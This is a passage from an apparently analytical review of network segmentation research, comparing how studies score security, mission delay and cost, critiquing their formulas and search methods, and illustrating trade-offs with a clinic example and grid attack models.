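There are many more ways to limit traffic between workstations than to separate networks by function, so Wagner and colleagues tested four examples. All four put the mission servers in a separate enclave. They differ in whether each mission team has its own enclave or the teams share three, and in whether the network also contains other computers, which sit in separate outer enclaves.

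To compare the designs, the researchers combine security and delay into a single number, which they call the unified metric. In its basic form, each part is the improvement over the undivided network divided by the larger of the two values:

security score = (security with the defence − security without it) / the larger of the two

delay score = (delay without the defence − delay with it) / the larger of the two

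Each score lies between −1 and 1, and a positive score is supposed to mean an improvement. The combined score is a weighted average of the two, with equal weights in the published results.

| Design | Security score | Delay score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four enclaves, divided by function | 0.322 | 0.944 | 0.63 |
| One enclave per team, with other computers | 0.037 | 0.657 | 0.34 |
| Three enclaves for the teams, with other computers | 0.185 | 0.951 | 0.56 |
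| One enclave per team, mission devices only | 0.130 | 0.804 | 0.46 |
| Three enclaves for the teams, mission devices only | 0.318 | 0.928 | 0.62 |

Grouping the teams into three shared enclaves, instead of giving each team its own, raised the combined score from 0.34 to 0.56 on the network with other computers, and from 0.46 to 0.62 on the network without them. Removing the other computers raised the score less. The paper does not explain why sharing helps, but one possible reason is that each additional enclave needs its own connection to the servers, which gives attackers another way in. Wagner and colleagues conclude that administrators should be cautious with this kind of segmentation, because a poor design can harm security.

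The design with four enclaves scores highest unless security receives less than about 5% of the weight, so the choice of equal weights hardly affects which design comes first. But equal weights do not give security and delay equal influence. Availability was already 0.852 without any defence, so it had little room to improve, while delay could fall almost to zero. For the design with four enclaves, delay contributes 0.47 of the score of 0.63 and security contributes 0.16.

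The security and delay scores are also hard to interpret because they are not calculated directly from the averages. Plain averages would give the design with four enclaves a security score of (0.968 − 0.852) / 0.968 = 0.12, but the published score is 0.322. The researchers first fit a bell curve to each design's results and multiply the area under it by the mean, partly to account for how much the results vary. A true probability curve always has an area of 1, so any differences in area must come from how the researchers scaled the curves, which the paper does not explain.

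This procedure gives positive security scores to all four designs that limit traffic between workstations, even though two of them had slightly lower average availability than the undivided network. It also gives the design with three team enclaves and other computers a better delay score than the design with four functional enclaves, which had the shortest average delay. An operator could reasonably prefer a design with more predictable results, but would need to see the average and the spread separately to make that choice. The score of 0.63, which the paper calls a 63% gain in effectiveness, is an average of two ratios with different bases and is not a percentage of anything an operator could observe.

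### A blocked connection that costs nothing

The delay in the simulation has only two components:

mission delay = time lost to compromise + time lost to cleansing

The measure counts the harm done by cleansing, which is part of the defence, but leaves out blocked traffic and extra work. In the published description, attackers can use services to move between enclaves, but the mission does not depend on those services. A planner finishes after one undisturbed day whether or not the firewall lets her reach the database. If the operator closed every connection, no attacker could get in, and the measure would show perfect availability and no delay, even though nobody could pass on a flight plan.

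An example from the clinic shows how this can reverse a ranking. The clinic performs 2,000 ultrasound examinations a year and is considering three network designs. In the shared design, the ultrasound machine is in the same enclave as the office computers, and an attack puts it out of use for ten working days once every two years on average. In the sealed design, the machine has its own enclave with no permitted traffic, and such an attack happens once every ten years on average. Staff have to carry the images to the office computers on a USB stick, which takes five minutes per examination. In the third design, the machine has its own enclave with one permitted connection, to the program that displays its images, and such an attack happens once every eight years on average.

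With eight-hour working days, the expected losses are:

| Design | Hours lost to attacks per year | Hours of extra work per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared enclave | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Sealed enclave | 8 | 167 | 175 |
| Own enclave, one connection | 10 | 0 | 10 |

A measure that counts only attacks ranks the sealed design first and the shared design last. Including the extra work makes the design with one connection the best and the sealed design the worst. With the shared design as the baseline, the sealed design's delay score would be (40 − 8) / 40 = 0.80 for attacks alone, but (40 − 175) / 175 = −0.77 with the extra work included.

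The sealed design saves 32 hours of attack losses a year compared with the shared one. That is just under one minute for each of the 2,000 examinations, so the sealed design is worthwhile only if carrying the images takes less time than that. Adding hours together is crude, because ten days without any scans may harm patients far more than many five-minute delays. A manager who takes that view could still prefer the sealed design. The USB stick also gives attackers a new route to the machine, so the estimate of one attack every ten years is probably too optimistic.

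The same problem would affect any program that used this delay measure to choose between designs, although the laboratory's own search program has a separate formula for mission impact. The delay measure includes no penalty for a blocked connection, so a design that blocked the one the ultrasound staff need would score no worse for it.

### Measuring what the mission achieves

Musman, Temin and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, start from the purpose of the mission. Their approach, which *Evaluating the Impact of Cyber Attacks on Missions* calls cyber mission impact assessment, links the capabilities of computer systems to an organisation's processes, and those processes to measures of success. Their military examples of these measures include the number of targets destroyed and the protection of friendly forces. A clinic might use the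 number of patients treated per day or the average wait for a scan.

The assessment needs to show which activities fulfil the mission, which computer systems support each activity, and how the effects of an attack change what the mission can do. With this information, a commander could judge whether to continue, wait for recovery or save part of the mission. Musman and colleagues considered these questions almost impossible to answer with the methods available at the time.

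Measures of success are useful because the same technical failure can have very different effects. Losing the clinic's ultrasound machine for two hours reduces device availability equally at any time, but overnight no patient waits longer, while on a busy morning 16 patients may need new appointments. A model of the clinic's work could treat a blocked connection like an attack and calculate how much longer the affected activity takes. MITRE's paper is about attacks, so an operator would have to add these effects of the defence.

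### Counting completed tasks

DeMoes and colleagues, most of them also at Lincoln Laboratory, measure mission performance as the share of tasks that the staff complete. They object that earlier measures count failures anywhere on the network, even on devices that the mission does not use. Their model checks only what appears in the mission map.

Each task has to pass five checks:

- there is enough time to complete it
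- any tasks it depends on are complete
- a suitable service is available
- the necessary data can be reached
- a suitable person and device are available

The task scores 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise. The mission's score is the average of its task scores, unless a failure affects something the whole mission requires, which makes the score 0. For example, if the clinic completes eight of its ten tasks and fails only to send appointment reminders and a staff newsletter, its score is 0.8. If one of the failures is access to patient records, and the clinic has decided that it cannot treat patients without them, the score is 0.

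This model can detect harm caused by a defence. If a firewall blocks the only path from a doctor's computer to the patient database, the task fails the check on data even without an attacker. The operator can also see which task failed and which missing item caused it. But the model works only if the map contains the connection. Also, a task that takes twice as long still scores 1 if it finishes within its time limit.

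DeMoes and colleagues tested how much the completeness of the map matters, using the same air operations mission. No complete map of that mission existed, so they built a plausible one with three tasks, where each task after the first depends on the previous one. Each task needs one person, one device, one service and one set of data. Each device and service has a 10% chance of being compromised. Each person has an 8.33% chance of being absent, based on the 2.5 days of leave that US military personnel receive each month.

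The full map gave a performance score of 0.5126. This is plausible, since a hand calculation from the published probabilities gives between 0.47 and 0.57, depending on whether the data can fail separately from the device that stores them. The score is low more because of how the imagined mission is set up than because of cyber attacks, since no colleague can replace an absent planner and a single failure stops every later task. DeMoes and colleagues doubt that a real mission would succeed only half the time.

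They then removed the connections from the map and assumed that any two items had a 60% chance of being connected. The published table gives exactly the same score, 0.5126, for this partial map. That is unlikely in a random simulation and conflicts with the paper's statement that fuller maps scored higher, so the figure may be a copying error. With almost no map, they drew the missing probabilities at random and the score fell to 0.2826. DeMoes and colleagues acknowledge that this result depends heavily on the probabilities they chose. They suggest a partial map may be good enough for some missions, but the experiment cannot show this because they did not compare the scores with a real mission's performance.

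### Finding another way to do the work

A mission can often continue after a failure because staff have another way to do the same work. Javorník and colleagues include these alternatives in their map of a trauma centre in a regional medical imaging system. The centre has to acquire images from either of two CT scanners, and a radiologist has to read them. A radiologist at the centre can read the images from a local archive, or one elsewhere can read them from a regional archive.

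In the map, an AND link means that the mission needs every item below the link, and an OR link means that it needs at least one. There are therefore four simplest working arrangements. Each combines one of the two scanners with either the local archive and local viewing software or the regional archive and remote viewing software. The regional archive needs its server and both connecting programs, one at each end. The local archive has a main copy and a spare, and needs only one of them.

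An operator who suspects an intruder in the local archive can use this map to see the effect of isolating the archive. Isolating one copy leaves local reading intact. Isolating both copies also makes the local viewing software useless, but the centre can still send its images to the remote radiologist. If the link to the regional archive is already down, isolating both local copies stops the mission.

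*Decision Support for Mission-Centric Network Security Management*, a follow-up paper by Javorník, Komárková and colleagues, uses the map to recommend changes to the network during an attack. They warn that any such change can also harm the mission, so their process considers only arrangements that meet all the mission's functional requirements. For each one, it uses an attack graph to find the attack most likely to succeed, then recommends the arrangement where that attack has the lowest probability of success. The administrators decide whether to make the change.

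This rules out a recommendation that would shut down the trauma centre, provided the map is correct. But the process treats all working arrangements as equally good for the mission. Suppose an attacker has a 60% chance of disrupting local reading with one exploit. Disrupting remote reading takes two exploits in turn, with chances of 80% and 50%, so the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The process would recommend remote reading even if the remote radiologist took an hour longer with each badly injured patient.

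The probabilities are also uncertain. Javorník and colleagues derive them from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public system for rating software flaws. Its exploitability ratings describe how easy a flaw is to exploit, but an easily exploited flaw may still attract few attackers. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing arrangements than for predicting how often an attack will succeed. The 2019 paper left tests on a real system to future work.

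### Estimating impact from expert judgement

A military commander may need to estimate a breach's effect on the mission soon after it happens, before anyone has traced every dependency. *An Approach to Estimate the Impact to Mission Functions Following a Cyber Breach* (Dondo, 2025) proposes a way to do this using expert judgement. Dondo works for Canada's defence research agency, and the paper appeared in a NATO journal. The method rates seven kinds of loss from 0 to 10: recovery costs, direct business losses, stolen information, damage to reputation, lost opportunities, harm to people's wellbeing, and harm to outsiders. If 40 of the 100 deck crew on a warship cannot work, the rating could be 4. The method then estimates the effect on each of the Canadian forces' five functions (command, sense, act, shield and sustain).

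The method uses fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong partly to more than one category. A loss rated 7.5, for example, is "medium" to a degree of 0.17 and "high" to a degree of 0.5. Rules such as "if all seven losses are low, the impact on command is low" then connect losses to effects. Three categories for each of seven losses give 3⁷ = 2,187 possible rules. That is too many to write by hand, so Dondo and two other experts agreed on the boundaries between levels of damage, and a program assigned each rule to a level based on how far its losses were from the lowest combination. The method combines the rules that apply and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1.

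The published results show that such a number needs careful interpretation. A mission with no losses receives an impact of 0.10, because the method reports the centre of the "low" category, which extends from 0 to 0.3. In one test, five kinds of loss were each rated 5 and the overall impact was 0.36. It stayed at 0.36 when Dondo reduced business losses and damage to reputation to zero, although the plain average over the five functions fell from 0.31 to 0.17. Dondo also reports a few cases in which the estimated impact rises and falls irregularly as the losses grow, and attributes them to the program's coarse sorting of the rules.

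No real breach provided data on all seven losses, so Dondo tested the method on simulated breaches. He argues that self-consistency is an acceptable substitute for validation where data are scarce. A self-consistency check can test whether the program follows the experts' rules, but the experts could still be wrong about what a breach does to a mission. The output is also too general for some decisions. Dondo points out that a frigate's captain who learns that the "act" function has failed still needs to know whether the ship can move.

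The method does count some harm from the defence, since recovery costs include the work that staff lose while a response team deals with the breach. But it adds this harm to the damage from the attack, so a commander cannot tell from the result whether a gentler response would have done less harm. It also applies only after a breach, so it would leave out the five minutes that a firewall rule adds to every ultrasound examination.

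## How a program searches for a segmentation design

A program that can score a design for security and mission impact can compare two of the clinic's designs in seconds. It still cannot score all 140 million combinations of groupings and permitted traffic, so it has to choose which ones to try. The program that Wagner and colleagues presented in 2017 does this in a loop. One part proposes a design, another simulates attacks on it and calculates a score, and the score influences the next proposal. After a set number of rounds, the program reports the best design it has scored, which may be good but is not guaranteed to be the best possible.

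### Simulated annealing

Each proposal is a small change to the current design. The program can split an enclave or merge several into one. It can add or remove a service, or move one end of a service to another enclave. It can also change how often the defender patches software or cleanses enclaves.

A program can get stuck if it undoes every change that doesn't improve the score. Suppose the clinic would be best off with its database server in a separate enclave and a single service leading into it. The program starts from the flat network and splits off the server, but leaves three services leading into the new enclave. The clinic now has an extra enclave to maintain and little extra security, so the score gets worse. If the program undoes the split, it never gets as far as removing the two unnecessary services.

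Simulated annealing deals with this by sometimes accepting a worse design, often at the start of the search and rarely at the end. The name comes from metalworking, where slow cooling lets hot metal settle into a stable structure. The program's "temperature", T, starts high and falls with each round. In the textbook version, the probability of accepting a design whose score is worse by an amount d is

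probability = e^(−d/T)

A design that is worse by 0.05 has a 95% chance of acceptance when T is 1, but an 8% chance when T is 0.02. The program always accepts a better design. It also keeps a copy of the best design so far, so that design isn't lost when the program moves to a worse one.

The temperature, T, has to suit the differences between scores. In the 2017 program, scores lie between 0 and 1, and T falls in equal steps from 1 to 0.02 over 50 rounds. By the textbook rule, a design that scores 0.05 worse would still have a 78% chance of being accepted in round 41. The program would therefore move between designs almost at random for most of the search and strongly favour improvements only in the last few rounds.

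The formula in the paper differs in using the sum of the two scores instead of their difference. Taken literally, it gives an 11% chance in round 41 if the two scores are 0.20 and 0.25. A missing pair of brackets would explain this, but the paper does not show which version the program used.

### The 2016 prototype and the choice of baseline

In a 2016 conference paper, *Towards Automated Cyber Decision Support*, Wagner and colleagues had already tried simulated annealing with a prototype they later called semi-automated. *A Trilevel Model for Segmentation of the Power Transmission Grid Cyber Network* (2021) summarises the study. The network belonged to an air operations centre with 40 missions, and the attacker was a "dumb" worm, a program that copies itself from device to device. The researchers judged each design by mission delay and device availability.

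The reported gain from such a search depends on the design it starts from. In the companion simulation by Wagner and colleagues, also of an air operations centre, the lowest-scoring segmented design had one enclave per mission team and a combined score of 0.34. The plain design with four enclaves, divided by function, scored 0.63. A search that started from the first design and found one scoring 0.60 would have raised the score by about three-quarters, but an administrator who followed the official advice would have done slightly better without a search. A fair test therefore compares the result with a sensible design made by hand, as well as with the starting point.

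### Scoring security, cost and mission together

The 2017 program needs no help from a person during the search, and it minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

combined risk = w₁ × security risk + w₂ × cost + w₃ × mission degradation

The weights add up to 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, and lower is better, unlike in the companion simulation's combined score. Security risk is the average share of time that intruders hold an enclave.

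Cost means the work of maintaining the enclaves:

cost = (e^(kN/M) − 1) / (e^k − 1)

N is the number of enclaves, M is the largest number that the IT staff can maintain, and k sets how sharply the cost rises. Wagner and colleagues chose M = 25 and k = 6, which gives a cost of 0.004 for four enclaves, 0.019 for nine, 0.30 for twenty and 1 for twenty-five. (The paper reports 0.016 for its nine-enclave design, slightly less than the formula gives.) Services do not enter the formula, so two enclaves have the same cost whether they hold one service or twenty between them.

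For mission degradation, Wagner and colleagues assume that the organisation has no mission map. They therefore count only cleansing and patching, which they expect to disrupt any mission. Patching usually interrupts work more briefly than cleansing, but the new version of a service may also work differently from the old one. The formula compares both rates with the fastest that the defender could choose, which is cleansing every 7 days and patching every 25:

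a = cleansing rate / fastest cleansing rate

p = patching rate / fastest patching rate

A = the largest of a, p and (0.7a + 0.3p)

mission degradation = (e^A − 1) / (e − 1)

The researchers take the largest value because either activity, at full speed, could stop the mission by itself. They chose the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to reflect the greater disruption from cleansing. But a weighted average of two numbers is never larger than both, so A always equals the larger of a and p, and the weights never affect the result. For example, patching every 30 days gives a p of 0.83, and the clinic could then cleanse its enclaves every 9 days instead of once a year without changing its mission score.

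The 2017 formula also leaves blocked connections out of the mission score. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) describes how a more divided network makes the mission less efficient, because communication between enclaves takes extra effort, but the formula does not include this loss of efficiency. It gives the clinic's ultrasound enclave the same mission score whether the enclave is sealed, with staff carrying every image on a USB stick, or has one permitted connection. The program would tend to select the sealed version, since removing a service can only improve security. Wagner and colleagues required at least three services to connect the network to the Internet, because otherwise the program could cut the network off completely, but this rule does not protect any connection inside the network.

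### What the 66 searches found

Wagner and colleagues ran the search 66 times, once for each way of dividing the weight among the three terms in steps of 0.1. Each search started from an undivided network with 15 services open to the Internet and ran for 50 rounds, which took three to five minutes on a laptop. The paper describes four of the resulting designs.

| Weight given to | Enclaves | Security risk | Cost | Mission degradation |
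|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost only | 1 | 0.670 | 0.0 | not given |
| Mission only | 1 | 0.810 | 0.0 | 0.013 |
| Security only | 9 | 0.165 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| Security 0.3, cost 0.4, mission 0.3 | 4 (implied by the cost) | 0.130 | 0.004 | 0.018 |

The first two results are unsurprising. When security has no weight, there is no reason to divide the network. Surprisingly, the search with mixed weights found a more secure design than the search for security alone, and that design had fewer enclaves and slower patching and cleansing.

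Wagner and colleagues attribute this to depth. The mixed design places some enclaves several steps away from the Internet, so an attacker must wait for a new flaw and use a new exploit at each step. The design also has fewer services in total. They think the weights on cost and mission forced the program to look for alternatives to adding enclaves or cleansing faster.

Depth may well explain why the mixed design is good, but not why the search for security alone failed to find it. The same designs were available to both searches. The security-only search would have scored the mixed design at 0.130, which is better than the 0.165 of the design it returned, so it had not found the best design when it stopped. The gain therefore does not show that an operator gets better security by giving it less weight.

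The final cleansing and patching rates also suggest that 50 rounds were too few. When only security counts, faster cleansing has no drawback, and the program could have shortened the interval to 7 days. It started at 365 days and stopped at 351. When only the mission counts, the best design under the formula is never to patch or cleanse, because a defender who does neither causes no degradation. That search reached only cleansing every 409 days and patching every 46. The mixed design cleansed its enclaves even less often than the security-only design, although much more frequent cleansing would not have changed its mission score.

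Wagner and colleagues also plotted the best score for each weighting and found several peaks and valleys in the middle, which they attribute to the complexity of the trade-offs. But the plot could not contain a valley if every search had found the best design for its weights. The combined score of any one design changes at a steady rate as weight moves from one term to another, so the best possible score halfway between two weightings is never lower than the average of the best scores at those two weightings. A valley means that a nearby search missed a better design, or that random variation in the simulation distorted the scores.

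Much of this would be easy to fix. The researchers already had the three separate scores for the designs they tested, so they could have pooled the designs from all 66 searches and recalculated each one's combined score under every weighting. The design with a risk of 0.130 would then have replaced the one with 0.165 in the search for security alone. They could also have run longer searches, since at the reported speed a laptop could complete at least 7,000 rounds in twelve hours.

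Each security score comes from a random simulation, so some designs score well partly by luck. A program that keeps the best of thousands of scores will tend to pick lucky designs, and more rounds would make this worse. The remedy is to simulate the few best designs again with new random events and use only the new scores. These simulations would also need to run long enough. If they mostly measure how long an attacker takes to arrive, as the published risk figures suggest, they exaggerate the benefit of depth.

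The 2017 study has no baseline like the plain design with four enclaves. Wagner and colleagues suggest that their program could produce better designs than human experts, but they did not ask an expert for a design to compare. The fall in risk from 0.670 to 0.130 is relative to a network with no internal boundaries, so it includes both the benefit of segmentation in general and the benefit of the search. To separate the two, a researcher could give an administrator an afternoon to segment the same network, and also score as many random designs as the program tried. Wagner and colleagues left tests on real or emulated networks to future work.

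### A mission score that does not fit its formula

The search that counted only the mission ended with cleansing every 409 days and patching every 46 days. With the stated maximum rates, the printed formula gives

a = 7/409 = 0.017

p = 25/46 = 0.543

mission degradation = (e^0.543 − 1) / (e − 1) = 0.42

The paper reports 0.013. The formula produces 0.013 if the plain daily patching rate, 1/46 = 0.022, replaces p, so the program may have skipped the division by the fastest rate. The printed formula or settings could also differ from those the researchers used, and the paper does not contain enough information to identify the cause.

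If the program did use the daily rate, the mission influenced the results much less than its weight suggests. Wagner and colleagues expect weekly cleansing to make many missions impossible to carry out. Under the printed formula, weekly cleansing gives a degradation of 1, the worst possible value, but with the daily rate it gives only 0.09. Similarly, with a mission weight of 0.3, patching every 46 days instead of every 30 would improve the combined score by 0.10 under the printed formula but by only 0.002 with the daily rate. An improvement of 0.002 is too small next to the changes in security to have much effect on the search.

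The published scores for the mixed design fit this explanation. Its combined score is

0.3 × 0.130 + 0.4 × 0.004 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.046

Security contributes 0.039 of the total, or about 85%, although the paper describes the three aims as having roughly equal importance. The mission scores from the printed formula would have strongly favoured less frequent patching, and the program might have recommended a different design if it had used them.

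### Weights as value judgements

Even with the arithmetic corrected, someone would still have to choose the weights. The three terms measure how long intruders hold an enclave, how much work the IT staff do, and how much disruption maintenance causes. The weights determine how much of an increase in one is acceptable in exchange for a decrease in another.

Suppose the program uses the mixed weights to compare four enclaves with nine, keeping patching and cleansing the same. Moving to nine raises the cost by 0.015, or 0.006 after weighting. Under these weights, the change is worthwhile if it lowers security risk by more than 0.02, which means intruders hold the average enclave for about a week less each year. A simulation can estimate that reduction, but whether it justifies maintaining five more enclaves depends on how much harm the clinic's patients could suffer and what else the administrator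 could do with the time.

Some of these judgements are less visible than the weights. The limit of 25 enclaves is one, because it looks like a technical setting. A clinic with one part-time administrator might set it at 12, which would raise the cost of nine enclaves from 0.019 to 0.22. With the same weights, moving from four enclaves to nine would then have to prevent about 100 days of intrusion a year, instead of one week, to be worthwhile. An operator who sees only the weights would not know that the limit had decided the choice between four enclaves and nine.

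Weighted sums can also hide reasonable designs completely. Imagine that the clinic has three options:

| Design | Security risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine segments | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Moderate segments | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Coarse segments | 0.50 | 0.10 |

With equal weights, the fine and coarse designs both score 0.30 and the moderate design scores 0.325. The fine design wins if security gets more weight, and the coarse design wins if cost does. A program that tried every possible weighting would therefore never recommend the moderate design, yet that design is the only option for a manager who can't accept a risk or a cost above 0.4.

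### Showing the trade-offs

A program can avoid this by reporting a set of designs and letting the operator choose among them. One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The designs that no other design dominates form the Pareto front. All three of the clinic's options are on the front, because each improvement in security raises the cost. Of the four designs from the 2017 study, the one for security alone is not on the front, because the mixed design is better on all three measures, so an operator can discard it without deciding how much security matters.

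*A Firewall Optimization for Threat-Resilient Micro-Segmentation in Power System Networks* (Sahu, Wlazlo and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to electricity companies. Its program decides how to group a company's substations behind firewalls. It uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of designs, combines parts of the better ones and makes random changes to the results. For a simulated company with 37 substations, the program found 30 designs, and the paper lists six of them.

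| Groups of substations | Firewalls | Security index (higher is better) | Line outage measure (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 14 | 2.88 | 1.23 |
| 12 | 16 | 4.21 | 1.03 |
| 15 | 20 | 5.68 | 1.03 |
| 18 | 18 | 6.87 | 0.41 |
| 21 | 34 | 8.38 | 0.41 |

The security index rises as each group contains less equipment that an intruder could reach, such as circuit breakers and power lines. The line outage measure reflects how strongly the loss of one power line would affect the flow on others. Both describe the damage an intruder could do after breaking into a group, but not how likely a break-in is.

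A manager can learn more from this table than from a single recommendation. Going from 18 groups to 21 raises the security index by about a fifth but requires almost twice as many firewalls, and the line outage measure does not improve. A company with a small budget might stop at 18. Sahu and colleagues point out that a company most concerned about line outages might prefer 6 groups to 21.

The table also includes a design with 15 groups that is worse than the one with 18 on every measure, so by the paper's own definition it does not belong on the front. Perhaps the researchers combined results from different runs, or one of the figures is a misprint. An operator can find such a mistake by comparing two rows, but could not have found it from a single combined score.

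Sahu and colleagues use the number of firewall rules as a fourth measure, but it adds nothing to the comparison because in all six designs it equals eight times the number of firewalls plus five. A program that treats rules and firewalls as separate aims may appear to balance four considerations when it balances only three. In a weighted sum, including both can give the same thing double weight.

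A front can still be too long for a person to use. An operator choosing among thirty designs with four measures each has 120 numbers to compare. A 2018 patent application from Raytheon BBN Technologies and the Florida Institute of Technology, *User Interface Supporting an Integrated Decision Engine for Evolving Defenses* (Eskridge, Carvalho and colleagues), describes a way to narrow the choice. Its genetic algorithm ranks designs with several weighted sums at once, including a "High Security" version that puts 80% of the weight on security. The operator can also set an upper limit on cost and ask for the most secure design within it. In the clinic's example, a limit of 0.40 would select the moderate design, which no weighting could select.

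The operator can also steer the search while it is running by adding their own design, or by requiring or forbidding a defence in a particular place. In one example, the first population has 30 designs. Some come from a library of arrangements that experienced users consider good starting points, and the program generates the rest at random. Including the library designs makes the program less likely to spend time rediscovering what an administrator already knows. The document is a patent application, so it is better evidence of what the program is meant to do than of how well it works.

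Steering could also cover some of what the 2017 mission formula leaves out. The clinic's staff know that the ultrasound images have to reach the office computers, even if nobody has drawn a mission map. If they can make that connection a fixed requirement, the program can't remove the connection to improve its security score.

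## Choosing defences against an attacker who adapts

In the 2017 search program, the simulated attacker uses the same rates against every design. Real attackers look for what the defender has neglected, so a design that scores best against one fixed attacker may do badly against another.

Suppose the clinic can afford one good sensor, which watches the traffic in an enclave and alerts the staff when to cleanse it. The clinic could put it in the office enclave or the website enclave. Attackers can send an infected email or exploit a flaw in the website. The table shows the hours of work the clinic loses per attack.

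| Sensor placed in | Attack by email | Attack through the website |
|---|---|---|
| Office enclave | 10 | 60 |
| Website enclave | 50 | 25 |

If 80% of past attacks came by email, the expected loss is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20 hours with the sensor in the office enclave and 45 hours with it in the website enclave. A program that relies on past attacks would choose the office. Once attackers notice this and switch to the website, the clinic loses 60 hours per attack, three times the estimate. The clinic could then move the sensor, but it would lose 50 hours per attack if attackers went back to email.

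The best place for the sensor depends on whether attackers know where it is. If they do, the website enclave is safer, because the worst result is a loss of 50 hours instead of 60. If they don't, the clinic can do better by choosing the location at random. With a one-in-three chance of the sensor being in the office enclave, the clinic loses about 37 hours on average from either attack. A clinic could move a sensor every week, but it could hardly do the same with its firewalls and servers. For a lasting design, it is more prudent to assume that attackers will learn the layout.

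### Breeding attacks and defences together

Coevolution is a genetic search with two populations, one of defences and one of attacks. In each round, the program scores the defences and attacks by running simulated contests between them. If most defences protect the website poorly, attacks through it become common, and defences that protect it well then score better.

Hemberg, Zipkin and colleagues (2018) applied this method to network segmentation in *Adversarial co-evolution of attack and defense in a segmented computer network environment*. The researchers fixed the enclaves in advance and tried four layouts, so their system (called AVAIL in *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security*) does not decide how to divide the network. The defender chooses which enclave holds each of the mission's devices and how sensitive the sensors are. The attacker chooses the number, strength and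 duration of the attacks on the enclaves. Malicious software then spreads at a set rate and delays the mission whenever it infects a device the mission needs. The program repeats the simulation with different random events and scores both sides by the average mission delay, which the defender tries to shorten and the attacker tries to lengthen.

The attacker in AVAIL adapts between rounds but cannot change its plan during an attack or steer the malicious software towards a particular device. It can make the attack more intense, which infects more devices but also makes detection more likely, as *A Trilevel Model for Segmentation of the Power Transmission Grid Cyber Network* explains.

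According to the 2020 account, AVAIL found strong attack patterns that the researchers had not identified beforehand, as well as device placements and sensor settings that kept delays short. The account includes no delay figures, so it doesn't show how much better these placements and settings were than an administrator's own.

Scoring by the average can also favour a risky defence. If half the attacks in the population come by email and half through the website, the clinic loses an average of 35 hours with the sensor in the office and 37.5 with it in the website enclave. The office scores better, but an attacker who knows about the sensor there can cause a loss of 60 hours. The coevolution program could instead score each defence by its worst result.

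The search can also cycle indefinitely. In the clinic's table, office sensors lead to website attacks, which lead to website sensors, which lead back to email attacks. Defences can lose their ability to stop email attacks during rounds in which no attacker uses email. And if one side becomes much too strong, it beats every opponent, so the scores no longer show which opponents to keep.

An attack or defence that wins the last round of a search may have beaten only the opponents it happened to meet. AVAIL therefore saves the results of many searches, tests a selection of the saved attacks against all the selected defences, and ranks them by several criteria, including the average and the worst case. This takes a lot of computation, since testing 100 attacks against 100 defences requires 10,000 contests, each with its own repeated simulations.

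### Letting the defender move first

Leader-follower optimisation assumes that the defender commits to a design and the attacker studies it before choosing the most damaging response. Using this method, the clinic would put the sensor in the website enclave.

The grid model in *A Trilevel Model for Segmentation of the Power Transmission Grid Cyber Network*, from Sandia National Laboratories, has a third participant, the operator of the electricity grid. An IT administrator first divides the control network. The attacker then breaks into a limited number of enclaves and disconnects equipment. Finally, the grid operator adjusts the remaining generators to supply as many customers as possible. In short, the model solves

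min over designs [ max over attacks [ min over operator responses (unmet demand) ] ]

The control network is shaped like a tree. A balancing authority, which keeps supply and demand equal across a region, communicates with control centres, which communicate with substations. The attacker has to start at a balancing authority and work downwards, and each enclave they enter uses one unit of a fixed budget. An attacker who reaches a substation's enclave can disconnect all the lines, generators and customers that the enclave controls.

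The smaller test grid has nine buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect, and a total demand of 315 megawatts (MW). Before segmentation, an attacker with five units can cause a complete blackout by taking the balancing authority, one control centre and the three substations that serve all the customers. The researchers tried several ways of adding enclaves.

| Enclaves added | Worst-case unmet demand (MW) |
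|---|---|
| One, at a control centre | 315 |
| One at each of the three levels | 315 |
| Two, at the control centres | 225 |
| Two, at the balancing authority | 190 |

With two more enclaves at the control centres, the attacker needs three units to get through the upper levels and has only two left for substations. The worst case falls by 28.6%, although the paper's introduction gives 31%.

The 190 MW in the last row conflicts with the model's rules. If the administrator divides only the balancing authority, the control centre that serves all the customers still has one enclave with one enclave above it. The original five-step attack would still cause a blackout, so the figure may be mislabelled or wrong.

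The result also depends heavily on the attacker's assumed budget. In the 225 MW design, an attacker with six units instead of five could take the balancing authority, both enclaves of the relevant control centre and all three substations, and black out the whole grid again. Against an attacker with eight units, the researchers needed six more enclaves to reach 225 MW. They suggest basing the budget on how many enclaves an intruder could probably enter before the detection systems raised an alert. This would be better than guessing, but a patient spy could still exceed that budget.

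On a 30-bus grid, an attacker with six units could cut off 119.2 MW, or 63% of demand, before segmentation. Adding four enclaves reduced this by 55.7%, to 52.8 MW. Without an extra enclave for the balancing authority on the low-voltage side, the attacker could have moved to that side and cut off 104.7 MW, which a planner who blocked only the original worst attack would have missed. The additional substation enclave lowered the worst case only from 53 to 52.8 MW, so a company might reasonably decide not to pay for it.

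The optimal design for this grid keeps the two substations with the largest demand under the same control centre enclave, although an administrator might instinctively separate them. The attacker has enough units to reach both even if they are separated, and keeping them together leaves the attacker nothing else worth taking.

The researchers describe their designs as provably optimal. The proof assumes upper limits for some of the variables, and they acknowledge that checking these limits is as hard as solving the problem itself. Their first version of the problem was still unsolved after 72 hours, so they rewrote it. Sahu and colleagues chose a genetic algorithm for their grid study because they considered the three-level model hard to solve and scale up. The three-level model assumes that additional enclaves never slow down grid operators, so its results show only the benefit of segmentation.

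### Choosing patches and firewall rules within a budget

*Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* (Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that compares defences for an ordinary office network, assuming that the attacker adapts to them. The program starts from a vulnerability scan and a list of possible fixes with their prices. It searches for combinations of fixes within the defender's budget and, for each combination, finds the sequence of attack steps most likely to succeed. The output is a Pareto front, the set of combinations for which better protection would require a higher price.

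In the paper's example, patching a flaw costs 1 unit and installing a new firewall costs 100, but adding a rule to an existing firewall is much cheaper. The first use of a fix can also cost more than later uses. If a flaw appears on 200 computers, paying a supplier to write a patch may cost less than protecting each computer separately, even though separate protection would be cheaper for one computer.

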